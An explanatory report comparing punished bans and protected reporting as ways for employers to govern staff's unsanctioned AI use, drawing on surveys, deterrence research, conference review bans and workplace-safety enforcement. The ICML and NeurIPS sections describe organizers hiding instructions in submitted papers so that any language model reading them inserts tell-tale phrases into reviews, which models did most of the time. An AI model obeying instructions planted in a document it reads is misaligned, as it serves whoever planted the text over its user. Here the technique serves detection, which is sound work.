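# Punishment or Protected Reporting: How Organizations Should Govern Their Staff's Use of AI Tools

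## Unsanctioned AI use at work and two ways of governing it

Unsanctioned AI use, which security researchers and the trade press mostly call shadow AI, means doing work with an AI tool that the employer has forbidden or never approved. Employees have long brought in software without asking their IT department, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of this goes on. Generative AI made it nearly effortless, since a chatbot needs no installation and is usually free.

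An employer who objects to unsanctioned AI use can respond in two broad ways. One is a punished ban, in which the employer prohibits some or all AI use and penalizes anyone who breaks the rule. The other is protected reporting, in which the employer invites staff to report what they use, what went wrong and what nearly went wrong, and promises not to punish them for what they report, usually with exceptions for reckless or malicious acts. Both approaches have a much longer record in aviation, hospitals and factory safety than with AI.

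Unsanctioned AI use at work varies a good deal. An account manager pastes a client's contract into a free chatbot to get a summary, which gives the client's terms to a company that has no agreement with the employer. A programmer installs a coding agent on a work laptop without asking. The agent's language model repeatedly chooses actions, and software tools carry them out with the programmer's access rights, so the agent can run commands, change files and install programs. An analyst has a chatbot write a market report and hands it in as her own work.

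The analyst's case is the least obvious, because she may have used a tool that the company pays for. Her use is unsanctioned only if the employer forbids staff to pass off AI text as their own or requires them to disclose it. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), a survey report from a company that sells software for guiding staff through workplace applications, similarly includes the use of approved tools with unauthorized data in its definition of shadow AI. This broader definition makes sense, since employers often forbid a particular use rather than the tool itself.

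### What an employer would like to know

Most basically, an organization needs to know who uses which AI tool, and on what data. A company can monitor the web traffic when someone pastes text into a chatbot from an office computer, but it cannot see the same paste made from a phone at home. Agents are harder to find. Canale and Soulis explain that a network monitor registers only an encrypted connection, often to a delivery network that unrelated services share, and that an inventory of installed products misses a script of a few dozen lines because the script has no installer. A model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic. Detection software can find some of this use, but far from all of it.

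Data from WalkMe suggest that executives underestimate how many AI-powered tools their organizations use. Executives in its survey guessed 21 on average, while usage data from more than 60 large organizations showed an average of 80. The comparison is rough because the executives and the usage data may not come from the same companies, and the 80 include approved tools. Still, executives cannot judge whether staff should be using a tool if they do not know it is there.

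Incidents are events in which AI use caused harm, such as a data leak, a wrong decision or deleted files. The harm may be obvious even when the AI's part in it is hidden. If the analyst's report contains a false AI-generated market figure and the company loses money on it, her manager will probably blame her carelessness. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. All but one of the organizations had seen unsanctioned use, and one interviewee estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people did it, yet the researchers observed no major incident. Little harm may have occurred, because the use they heard about was mostly people typing into chatbots and reviewing the answers, with no agents and nothing safety-critical. But they also found that such use bypasses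 the records an investigator would rely on, so an operator could have had a modest incident and never traced it to AI.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone caught it. For example, an analyst notices an invented statistic the evening before a report goes out, or a programmer's agent deletes the wrong folder but a backup happens to exist. Often only one person knows, and reporting the event means admitting to using a forbidden tool. Software can sometimes detect an agent on a laptop, but it cannot detect a mistake that someone quietly fixed, so organizations depend almost entirely on voluntary reports to learn about near misses. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026), a trade-press article in Human Resources Director, reports that more than half of businesses in research commissioned by the identity-management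 company Okta had an AI-related security incident or close call in the past year. That figure combines incidents with close calls, and it can only include events known to someone willing to mention them.

### How common it is

The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), came from the University of Melbourne and was funded by the university and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people, 32,352 of whom had jobs, in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Among employees who use AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines (13% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often). Sixty-one percent had avoided revealing that they used AI, 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own, and 48% had put company information, such as financial or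 customer data, into a public tool. Fifty-six percent said that using AI had led them to make errors.

This is the strongest evidence on the question. The samples match each country's adult population in age, gender and region, and the university team designed and analysed the survey independently of KPMG, which sells advice on AI. Respondents answered anonymously, but the researchers suspect that the true rates are higher still, because people tend to give answers that look respectable. The 61% figure measures secrecy rather than rule-breaking, since people also hide AI use that their employer allows. The fieldwork is nearly two years old and predates much of the spread of coding agents.

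Companies that sell workplace technology have produced most of the newer numbers. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling IT failures, hired a polling firm to survey office staff, and Janke (2026) reported the results in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*. The computer maker Lenovo ran a survey that Human Resources Director covered in *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The table also includes the Melbourne study, WalkMe's survey, Okta's research and a poll by the careers site Resume Now.

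| Source | Who paid | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | KPMG, University of Melbourne | Employees who use AI, 47 countries, Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Ever used AI against policy | 44% |
| WalkMe | WalkMe (owned by SAP) | 2,050 office workers at employers with 1,000 or more staff, early 2026 | Used an unapproved AI tool in the past 30 days | 45% |
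| Janke | PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, firms with revenue of $500 million or more, April 2026 | Ever used AI while believing that policy forbade it | 66% of AI users |
| Human Resources Director, on Okta | Okta | Workers, reported June 2026 | Use AI tools the employer has not approved | 52% |
| Human Resources Director, on Resume Now | Resume Now | 1,020 employees, May 2026 | Used personally sourced AI tools for work | 76% |
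| Human Resources Director, on Lenovo | Lenovo | 6,000 employees at employers with 1,000 or more staff, 12 countries, Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Use AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20% to 33% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from how the questions were worded. Resume Now's 76% includes people whose employers had no rule to break, since 41% of its respondents had received no AI tools, training or guidance. PagerDuty's 66% depends on what workers believed the policy to be, and some may have been wrong. A question about the past month will also produce a lower figure than one about a whole career. The lowest figures come from the narrowest question, which covers only secret use. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two Australian surveys from 2024 in which 27% of respondents and 21% of white-collar workers used generative AI secretly. Those figures exclude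 workers whose managers knew and did not object.

PagerDuty, Okta and WalkMe all sell products that look more necessary the more uncontrolled AI use there is, and none has a reason to choose the survey question that gives the smallest number. Their findings deserve less weight than the Melbourne study's, but they do not contradict it. Together, the findings suggest that roughly half of the office workers who use AI have at some point broken or bypassed the rules, and that in large companies a little under half of all office workers do so in any given month. Attitudes are also shifting quickly. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in August that, in a WalkMe poll of 2,037 US workers, the share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own had fallen from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year.

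### How employers respond now

The best-known early response was Samsung's 2023 ban on staff use of generative AI tools, which it imposed after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Few employers seem to have imposed a similar ban. In the Melbourne study, 41% of employees reported a policy or guidance on generative AI, 6% a ban, and 34% neither, while 19% did not know.

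Workers whose employers had banned generative AI were the most likely to admit to misconduct. Gillespie and colleagues measured a group of behaviours that includes breaking AI policy and uploading sensitive or copyrighted material. They found rates of 67% under a ban, 56% where the employer had issued guidance and 33% where it had no policy. They suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but these figures don't establish that. A company may have banned AI because its staff were already misusing it, and workers whose employer has no policy cannot break one, which lowers the rate for that group. The figures do show that a lot of forbidden use continues under a ban.

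In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 78% of 1,700 senior leaders said they need to discipline employees for shadow AI use, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, added that 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and concluded that executives were threatening to punish behaviour they had never told workers was prohibited. Yet 62% of the same leaders thought people overstate the risk of shadow AI compared with the risk of using AI too little.

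In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of workers who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as warnings or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback. These results are closer to WalkMe's than they seem, because WalkMe's 21% is a share of all workers, not just rule-breakers. If every worker WalkMe counted as warned was among the 45% who had recently used an unapproved tool, then about 47% of that group had received a warning, though the real share is probably lower. Either way, formal responses are not rare, but at least half of those who recently went around the rules seem never to have had one.

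### The two arguments

The case for a punished ban rests on three premises:

1. Staff weigh the expected penalty before they use a forbidden tool.
2. The employer can detect enough use to make that penalty matter.
3. Less use means less harm.

The reasoning relies on deterrence, which prevents an act through the penalty a person expects for it. Suppose a worker gains *b* from a day's use of the tool, has a chance *p* of being caught that day, and would lose *L* if caught. A worker who calculates this way will stop when *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. For example, with invented numbers, if the tool saves effort worth $50 a day and a formal warning would do $5,000 of damage to a career, the ban works only if the daily chance of detection is above 1%. PagerDuty's 48% is the chance of ever having faced consequences, so it can't be compared directly with that daily threshold. One warning in a year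 of using a chatbot every working day amounts to a daily risk of less than half a percent.

The third premise can fail even if the first two hold. A ban may deter careful employees, who would have checked the chatbot's answers and kept client names out of it, but not careless ones. It may also move use from office computers to personal phones, where a mistake does the same damage and leaves less evidence. Harish Peri, an Okta executive, makes roughly this objection in Human Resources Director, saying that bans drive use out of view. The mechanism is plausible, but Okta sells the alternative, so Peri's claim needs independent evidence.

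The case for protected reporting needs more:

1. The employer cannot otherwise see most unsanctioned use, or the incidents and near misses that come with it.
2. Fear of punishment is a main cause of silence.
3. Protection from punishment raises reporting.
4. Somebody acts on the reports.
5. The deterrence lost is worth less than the information gained.

The first premise is the best supported so far, at least for near misses. The second is open to doubt, because people also hide AI use out of embarrassment, and an employer's promise not to discipline them doesn't change what colleagues will think. Even if fear of punishment is the main cause, staff may not believe the promise, in which case the third premise fails. The fourth is easy to overlook. Reports of client data in chatbots prevent nothing if no one acts on them, but even one can prevent a good deal if it leads the company to buy an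 approved tool that does the same job.

Most of the disagreement is over the fifth premise, which depends on how many people an employer catches. An employer that catches few people deters little with its penalties, so it gives up little by waiving them for those who come forward. A waiver could weaken deterrence much more if the employer catches many people, especially if staff learn to break the rule and then report themselves to avoid punishment. Evidence that bans deter badly therefore supports protected reporting but is not enough to establish the case for it, since both policies could fail in the same company.

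An employer can also combine the two policies by keeping the ban, punishing people it catches, and sparing those who report themselves first. Under this policy, the account manager would keep a clean record by telling the security team about the pasted contract that afternoon, but would be punished if an audit exposed it six months later. The dispute then narrows to whether an employer should be free to use a person's own report against them, and for which kinds of conduct.

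### What "governs better" means

One policy governs better than another if it brings more problems to light, leads to less harm and treats people more fairly. All three are hard to measure. If a company goes from five AI reports a year to fifty, it may have had more incidents, or staff may have reported a larger share of them. To tell which, the company needs a count that does not depend on staff choosing to report, such as one from audits or logs. No such count is likely to exist for near misses.

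Harm means leaks, bad decisions and lost files, weighted by severity. A policy that reduces the number of chatbot sessions without reducing this harm has achieved little. The useful work that a ban prevents also counts against it.

Fairness depends on whether people knew the rule and whether it applies to everyone. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leadership than to the rest of the workforce. When a company applies its rules unevenly, punishing a junior employee is hard to defend, even if it works as a deterrent. But the client whose contract went into the chatbot may also reasonably want someone to answer for it, and a promise of immunity (no punishment for an act the person reports) can rule that out. Where the three standards conflict, harm should usually weigh most, because the main reason to want problems reported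 is to prevent the next leak or bad decision.

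## Deterrence: when bans with penalties change behaviour

The comparison of *p* × *L* with *b* comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that people break rules when they expect to be better off by doing so. Becker expressed this using utility, U, the value a person places on an outcome. Someone who would have *Y* after getting away with an offence, and would lose *f* if caught, expects a utility of *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*) from offending. They offend if this exceeds the utility they expect from not offending. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to comparing *p* × *L* with *b*.

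In this simple version, detection and severity are interchangeable. If a 1% daily chance of detection would stop someone using a chatbot, so would a 0.5% chance with a penalty twice as severe. Harsher penalties are tempting because they cost almost nothing to announce, while monitoring costs money and annoys people.

Research on crime suggests that harsher penalties are a poor substitute for a higher chance of being caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found far more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. Nearly all of that evidence concerned the chance of being caught, not the chance of being punished afterwards. Becker had already noticed that offenders seem to respond more to certainty, but his model can explain this only if they like taking risks. A simpler explanation is that penalties are distant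 and few people know exactly what they would be, whereas getting caught is immediate and embarrassing even if no punishment follows.

Nagin also named two gaps in the research that matter for employers. Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, and criminologists know little about how perceptions follow real changes in enforcement. The other gap concerns the effect of punishment on the person who receives it, which may be to make them more likely to offend again. In an office, perceptions of risk are probably vague, since workers who don't know which AI tools their employer has approved can hardly estimate the risk of using the others.

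Nagin's evidence comes from police and prisons, and may not fully apply to workplaces. An employer can act within days, and an office worker has a salary and a reference to lose, so a mild penalty might deter more at work than in criminal justice. But forbidden AI use often helps the person who is supposed to police it. A manager whose team meets its deadlines thanks to a chatbot has little reason to look for violations.

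### Why staff break security rules

In *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (2019), Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel combined 35 articles on why employees break security rules, for example by sharing passwords or installing unapproved software. They found that sanctions reduced rule-breaking overall, but that deterrence explained malicious acts better than well-meant ones. Deterrence also worked better in countries where people defer to authority and dislike uncertainty. Most unauthorized AI use is well-meant, which suggests that penalties would deter it less than they deter malicious rule-breaking.

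*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019), by Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot, pooled 95 papers and sorted 401 explanatory variables into 17 categories. People's attitudes to the rules, their own ethics and their sense of what colleagues expected were more strongly associated with compliance than expected punishment was.

Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance had offered one reason in *Neutralization* (2010). They borrowed from criminology the idea that people talk themselves out of guilt before they break a rule, for instance by deciding that nobody will get hurt or that the work can't be done any other way. Employees who accepted such excuses were more inclined to break security rules, and once the excuses were taken into account, the threat of sanctions predicted little. *A New Perspective on Neutralization and Deterrence* (2017), by Mario Silic, Jordan Barlow and Andrea Back, applied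 the idea to unapproved software. The excuse that predicted its use was the belief that good work earns a person the right to an occasional breach. An analyst with years of solid reports behind her could easily use this excuse to hand in one written by a chatbot.

Most of this research uses questionnaires, often about invented situations. People who intend to obey a rule may also be the ones who tell a researcher that breaking it is dangerous. If so, the correlation is weak evidence of how a real threat would change behaviour. A better test would count breaches independently under a real ban with real penalties.

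### The ICML 2026 ban

One such test took place in academic publishing in 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest venues in its field, and in computer science a conference paper counts much as a journal article does elsewhere. Volunteer researchers review the submissions, and anyone submitting a paper must nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it published two rules. The conservative rule banned language models at every stage of reviewing, while the permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers who broke their rule risked the rejection of their own submissions.

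The organizers surveyed past reviewers before settling on this. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, reported that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. The two surveys were small, with 150 and 74 replies. The organizers also asked how people who preferred to use AI would behave if the conference bound them to the ban, and concluded that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They expected less conflict than under a uniform ban because reviewers would mostly be opting in.

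Of the 16,824 reviewers who then stated a preference, 16% chose the ban, 34% chose the permissive rule and 50% accepted either. The organizers did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule. Almost everyone under the ban had asked for it or agreed to it. Few employees get that choice, so this case is unusually favourable to compliance.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the chairs enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's file telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The chance that a human reviewer would happen to use both phrases is less than one in ten billion, and a person checked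 every match to rule out reviewers who had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The chairs estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban.

The chairs found 795 violating reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 398 were the nominated reviewers for submissions to the conference, and the chairs rejected the 497 papers attached to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no paper at stake in this way, so the main penalty could not apply to them. The chairs also deleted the offending reviews and expelled from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

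The case shows that an organization can detect breaches of an AI ban among thousands of people, with almost no risk of accusing the innocent, and punish them within weeks. Employers should be cautious about expecting the same result. ICML controlled the documents that reviewers worked on, and a reviewer who pasted in a model's answer returned the evidence to the conference. Most of what an employer's staff write contains no such mark, and when someone asks a chatbot for advice and then writes the memo alone, there is no returned text to check.

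### How many the chairs missed

The chairs acknowledged that the method was not hard to get around and might catch only the most careless use, where a reviewer gave the model the file and copied out its answer. Its existence had also been public for almost the whole review period. A later survey shows how much it missed. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues, several of whom had organized the conference, surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously in July, after ICML announced its decisions. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway.

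That figure allows a rough estimate of *p*. About 11,300 of the 17,886 reviewers (63%) worked under the ban. The survey excluded those the chairs had caught. If 22.5% of the rest used AI, about 2,400 people broke the rule without being caught, while the chairs caught 506. The chairs therefore caught about one rule-breaker in six. Only around 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and the most highly rated reviewers were overrepresented, although reweighting for this barely changed the result.

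The real rate of detection was probably lower. Kim and colleagues also ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-written text, which marked only about half of the reviews under the ban as human-written. The ban covered polishing as well as drafting, so if the classifier is right, nearly all the others broke it. That would mean about 25,000 breaches, of which the hidden phrases exposed about 3%. Pangram makes mistakes, but it would have to be wrong very often for the true count to be as low as the survey's.

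Suppose the one-in-six figure is right. ICML accepted about 27% of submissions, so a reviewer caught cheating typically lost a paper with roughly a one-in-four chance of publication. A reviewer who cheated ran a one-in-six risk of that loss, some embarrassment and the delay of submitting elsewhere. In return, a model saved hours across several reviews, and 76% of the AI-using reviewers in the survey said it had saved them time. Many people could weigh the risk against the time saved and decide to cheat, though others surely never weighed them.

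Kim and colleagues also measured the ban's effect on behaviour. Among reviewers who had accepted either rule and whose papers allowed both, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Pangram classified 48.2% of the sampled reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule. This modest difference of 13 percentage points is the best available estimate of the effect of a ban with penalties compared with a more lenient policy. Reviewers who had actively chosen the ban had more of their reviews classified as human-written, but the classifier still found signs of AI in about 41% of them.

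Fear of punishment may account for only part of the 13 points. Among reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62% mentioned complying with the policy, and many also said that they distrusted the models or wanted to form their own judgment. People can obey a rule without thinking about the penalty. Separating the effect of the penalty from that of the rule would require a group of reviewers under a ban with no penalty, which ICML did not have. An employer who announced a ban without enforcing it might get much of the same effect from conscientious staff and none from the others.

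The reviewers' excuses resemble those in the security research. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload and lack of time, and many had been unsure what was allowed. That uncertainty was worse under the permissive rule, where 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, such as asking the model to brainstorm feedback or draft part of the review. Hidden phrases also appeared in 2.9% of reviews under the permissive rule, about twice the rate under the ban, but the chairs took no action.

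### Whether less AI use meant less harm

A ban with penalties is based on the premise that less AI use means less harm, and an experiment at ICML provided a rare test of it. Kim and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed either rule and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others. Average scores differed by 0.01 points on a six-point scale. Reviews written under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and the area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, rated them very slightly better. The difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared randomly assigned reviewers on the same paper.

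The ban did not noticeably improve reviews or make them much worse. Many reviewers ignored it, which would shrink any true difference, and area chairs may simply like smooth prose. The results also don't measure the harm that authors cared about most. For 29% of papers, the authors had required the ban, and some researchers objected to handing other people's unpublished work to a company's servers. Similarly, a ban on pasting client contracts into a free chatbot is meant to keep them confidential, so the quality of the summaries doesn't show whether it worked.

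Many respondents no longer expected enforcement to work. Asked what policy they would want if people did not fully comply, they mostly wrote about how hard any rule would be to enforce. Some wanted a complete ban, arguing that no looser rule would work because any permitted use would spread. Others thought unenforceable restrictions would "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Several proposed that the conference provide a vetted model that logs its use, much as an employer might buy an approved tool.

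Nobody has yet shown whether the punished reviewers behaved differently afterwards. The survey excluded them, and ICML has not held another conference since. Some wrote to the chairs accepting responsibility, but letters sent after losing a paper are weak evidence that the reviewers changed their behaviour.

### What other conferences did

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried the same method in its 2026 review. Reviewers may use AI for background research but may not upload submissions to chatbots, because the papers are confidential. The organizers hid instructions in the papers, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) described the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found a hidden instruction and at first rejected the paper, assuming its authors had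 planted it to win a good review. He changed his mind when he found another one elsewhere. Auer objected that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of AI-written reviews. Both reactions are plausible, but neither Shah nor Auer offered a count.

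The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, went further and required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The rule stated that breaches could lead to rejection but did not mention a detector. The chairs then ran Pangram on 969 submissions, and NeurIPS reported in June that the classifier had flagged every passage in 28.2% of them, up from 8.2% of the previous year's papers. AI-written text increased in the conference's other tracks too, so the rule did not cause the rise. But the attestation and stated penalty evidently did not prevent it, which fits Nagin's finding that people respond to the chance of being caught.

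The chairs rejected 178 papers outright and gave authors the chance to prove that they had done the substantive work on 123 more, for example with a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. A paper normally had to score at least 90% on a stricter version of the test for automatic rejection, but 50% was enough if the authors had denied using AI or failed to mention it. Authors who had disclosed the same use could avoid automatic rejection, much as some regulators are more lenient with those who report themselves. The chairs had good reason to trust the classifier on purely human writing, since none of 159 papers accepted by another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, scored 50% or more. However, they used only ten text samples to check that it would not flag the copy-editing their rule allowed.

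ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, instead allowed AI use if people disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025 it threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, and to reject the submissions of reviewers who posted reviews full of false claims. ICLR later explained that the organizers were cautious about punishing people based on a detector's results alone. They ran two classifiers on more than 75,000 reviews, told the area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely machine-written, and left the chairs to judge the reviews' quality. For papers, they looked for references to nonexistent publications, and at least three people checked each suspect paper before the conference rejected it.

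A made-up reference is better evidence than a classifier's score because it shows carelessness directly, without anyone having to guess how the text was produced. An employer could likewise discipline an analyst for an invented market figure instead of for using a chatbot. This would miss harm that leaves no trace in the finished work, such as a client's contract ending up on another company's server, and the employer could act only after something went wrong. For ordinary office writing, though, it avoids the main weakness of most AI rules, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) traces to enforcement. The paper describes self-certification, in which reviewers vouch for their own compliance, as still the predominant approach.

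### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A ban can also work by blocking a tool, without threatening the people who use it. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned at the end of the month. The authority acted against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so Italians who kept using the tool had little reason to fear punishment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated Italy's ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, and compared the change in Italians' activity after the ban with the change in Austria and France, which had no ban. On the first two working days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization were about half as likely to publish a release (a finished version of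 a program). The difference vanished over the next three working days.

People in Italy seem to have found ways around the ChatGPT ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban and averaged about 21 percentage points above the expected level that week. Use of a less visible form of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by about 9%.

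The estimated 50% fall in output is uncertain, partly because releases are rare. On a normal day, only about 2.4% of these programmers published one. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or among programmers who listed no organization. The search data cover the whole country, so they can't show that the same programmers got around the block. Some may have gone back to working without the chatbot, which was then only a few months old.

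*Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of how language models affect software development, also used the Italian ban and found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. It reports the same rise in searches for virtual private networks and a return to normal once the ban ended. The smaller estimate is more plausible as a general effect, though it may understate the loss because anyone who got around the block still had the tool.

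For employers, the searches matter more than the lost output. When a block carries no penalty for users, people who value the tool look for a way past it within a working day. Canale and Soulis similarly expect that blocking tools on office computers will push their use onto personal devices, where the employer can't see it. The Italian case gives this some support, but it can't show what would have happened if each person had also faced a penalty, as they normally would under an employer's ban.

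### What software on a work computer can detect

If the certainty of punishment matters most, the value of a ban with penalties depends heavily on how well the employer can detect violations. AI agents are the hardest and probably the most dangerous case, since they act with the user's own access rights. Canale and Soulis tested their own program, Agent Detector, which scans a Windows computer once an hour. It checks which programs are communicating with an AI service, whether those programs also run commands, and which AI tools are installed and how they are set up. It doesn't read the content of anyone's work. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's policy, which the user must acknowledge, and leaves the agent running.

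The test used 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, all run five times on one workstation. Three of the harmless workloads behaved exactly like agents but connected to an ordinary service instead of an AI one. Agent Detector found ten of the agents in all five runs and the other two in three of the five, and it raised no alarm over the harmless workloads. Two simpler rules, based only on how programs behaved, missed some of the agents and raised false alarms on four of the harmless workloads, including all three imitations. A detector that looked for known products found none of the 12 agents, because none of them was a product.

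Those results come from favourable conditions. Canale and Soulis scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when the evidence was freshest, and they had used some of the same cases to correct earlier errors in the program. In everyday use, an hourly scan would detect fewer agents, and it cannot detect some kinds at all. Someone determined to hide an agent can succeed. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four, and an employer with thousands of laptops would need a far lower rate before disciplining anyone because of an alert.

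Even a correct alert may not show that anyone broke a rule. On the real workstation, the program reported two background services of AI applications as active, but such services run whether or not anyone is using the applications. It also found traces of tools that had already been uninstalled. An earlier version reported leftovers of a product that had never been on the machine, because another product had started using the same folder. A company that doesn't let employees explain could easily punish someone for software that came bundled with an approved program.

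Canale and Soulis chose to inform users partly because they think most people run agents in good faith and may not know that a policy exists. Employers already have tools to block agents if they want to. Informing users is also easier to defend legally, at least in Europe. Under EU data protection law, an employer must tell staff about this kind of monitoring and should expect to formally assess its risks. French companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing it, and the French regulator generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive. French employers therefore can't raise *p* without limit, however much they are willing to spend.

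A notice that appears while the agent is running should make detection feel more certain, even without a penalty. It also gives the employee a reason to talk to the IT department before an incident occurs. Canale and Soulis tested only whether the program finds agents, and nobody has yet measured whether people who acknowledge the notice stop using the agents.

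## Punishing the firm or the worker: evidence from occupational safety

Workplace safety has a much longer record of penalties than AI use does, but arguments about it often fail to separate punishing the firm from punishing the worker. When a machine without a guard crushes a worker's hand, a government inspector can fine the employer for the missing guard, and the employer can discipline the worker for reaching in. The fine can lead the employer to fit a guard, while the discipline can lead the worker to take more care or to not report the next injury.

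### Fining the employer

Most of the US evidence concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules. The effect of its inspections is hard to measure because inspectors go where they expect trouble. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reports in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) that OSHA inspects after deaths, serious injuries and complaints, and targets employers with many injuries. A workplace picked after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary statistical comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

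California's state safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. This is the best evidence that enforcement against employers prevents injuries, although it comes from one state.

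Penalties can also influence firms that no inspector visits. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020), it did so whenever the fine reached $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Firms fined just above and just below that cutoff probably differ little except in publicity, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used it to isolate the effect of publicity, and found that other facilities then complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. JLC's *Study*, a trade-press summary of the research, puts the improvement among nearby facilities at 73%.

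Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from their own workers. If so, publicity works best where workers hear about violations and can do something about them. An American Economic Association summary suggests that the decline of unions and local news may have weakened publicity's effect.

The wider literature gives less support to the idea that the threat of enforcement alone improves safety. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. They found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or fine, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, also reports in its summary *Inspections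 with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015) that the chance of an inspection was less effective than an actual penalty.

Johnson's result can be reconciled with this. The press releases changed the behaviour of firms that OSHA had not fined, but news of a large fine nearby is far more vivid than a small annual chance of a visit, which fits the earlier evidence that deterrence depends on the risk people perceive. The California result is harder to reconcile with the finding on inspections without penalties, because Levine and colleagues compared all the randomly inspected workplaces with the controls, whatever the inspector had found. The average effect could still come mostly from the workplaces that received fines.

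It is unclear how reliable the literature is as a whole. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues examined it in a Cochrane systematic review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, and called for better-designed studies, preferably randomized trials.

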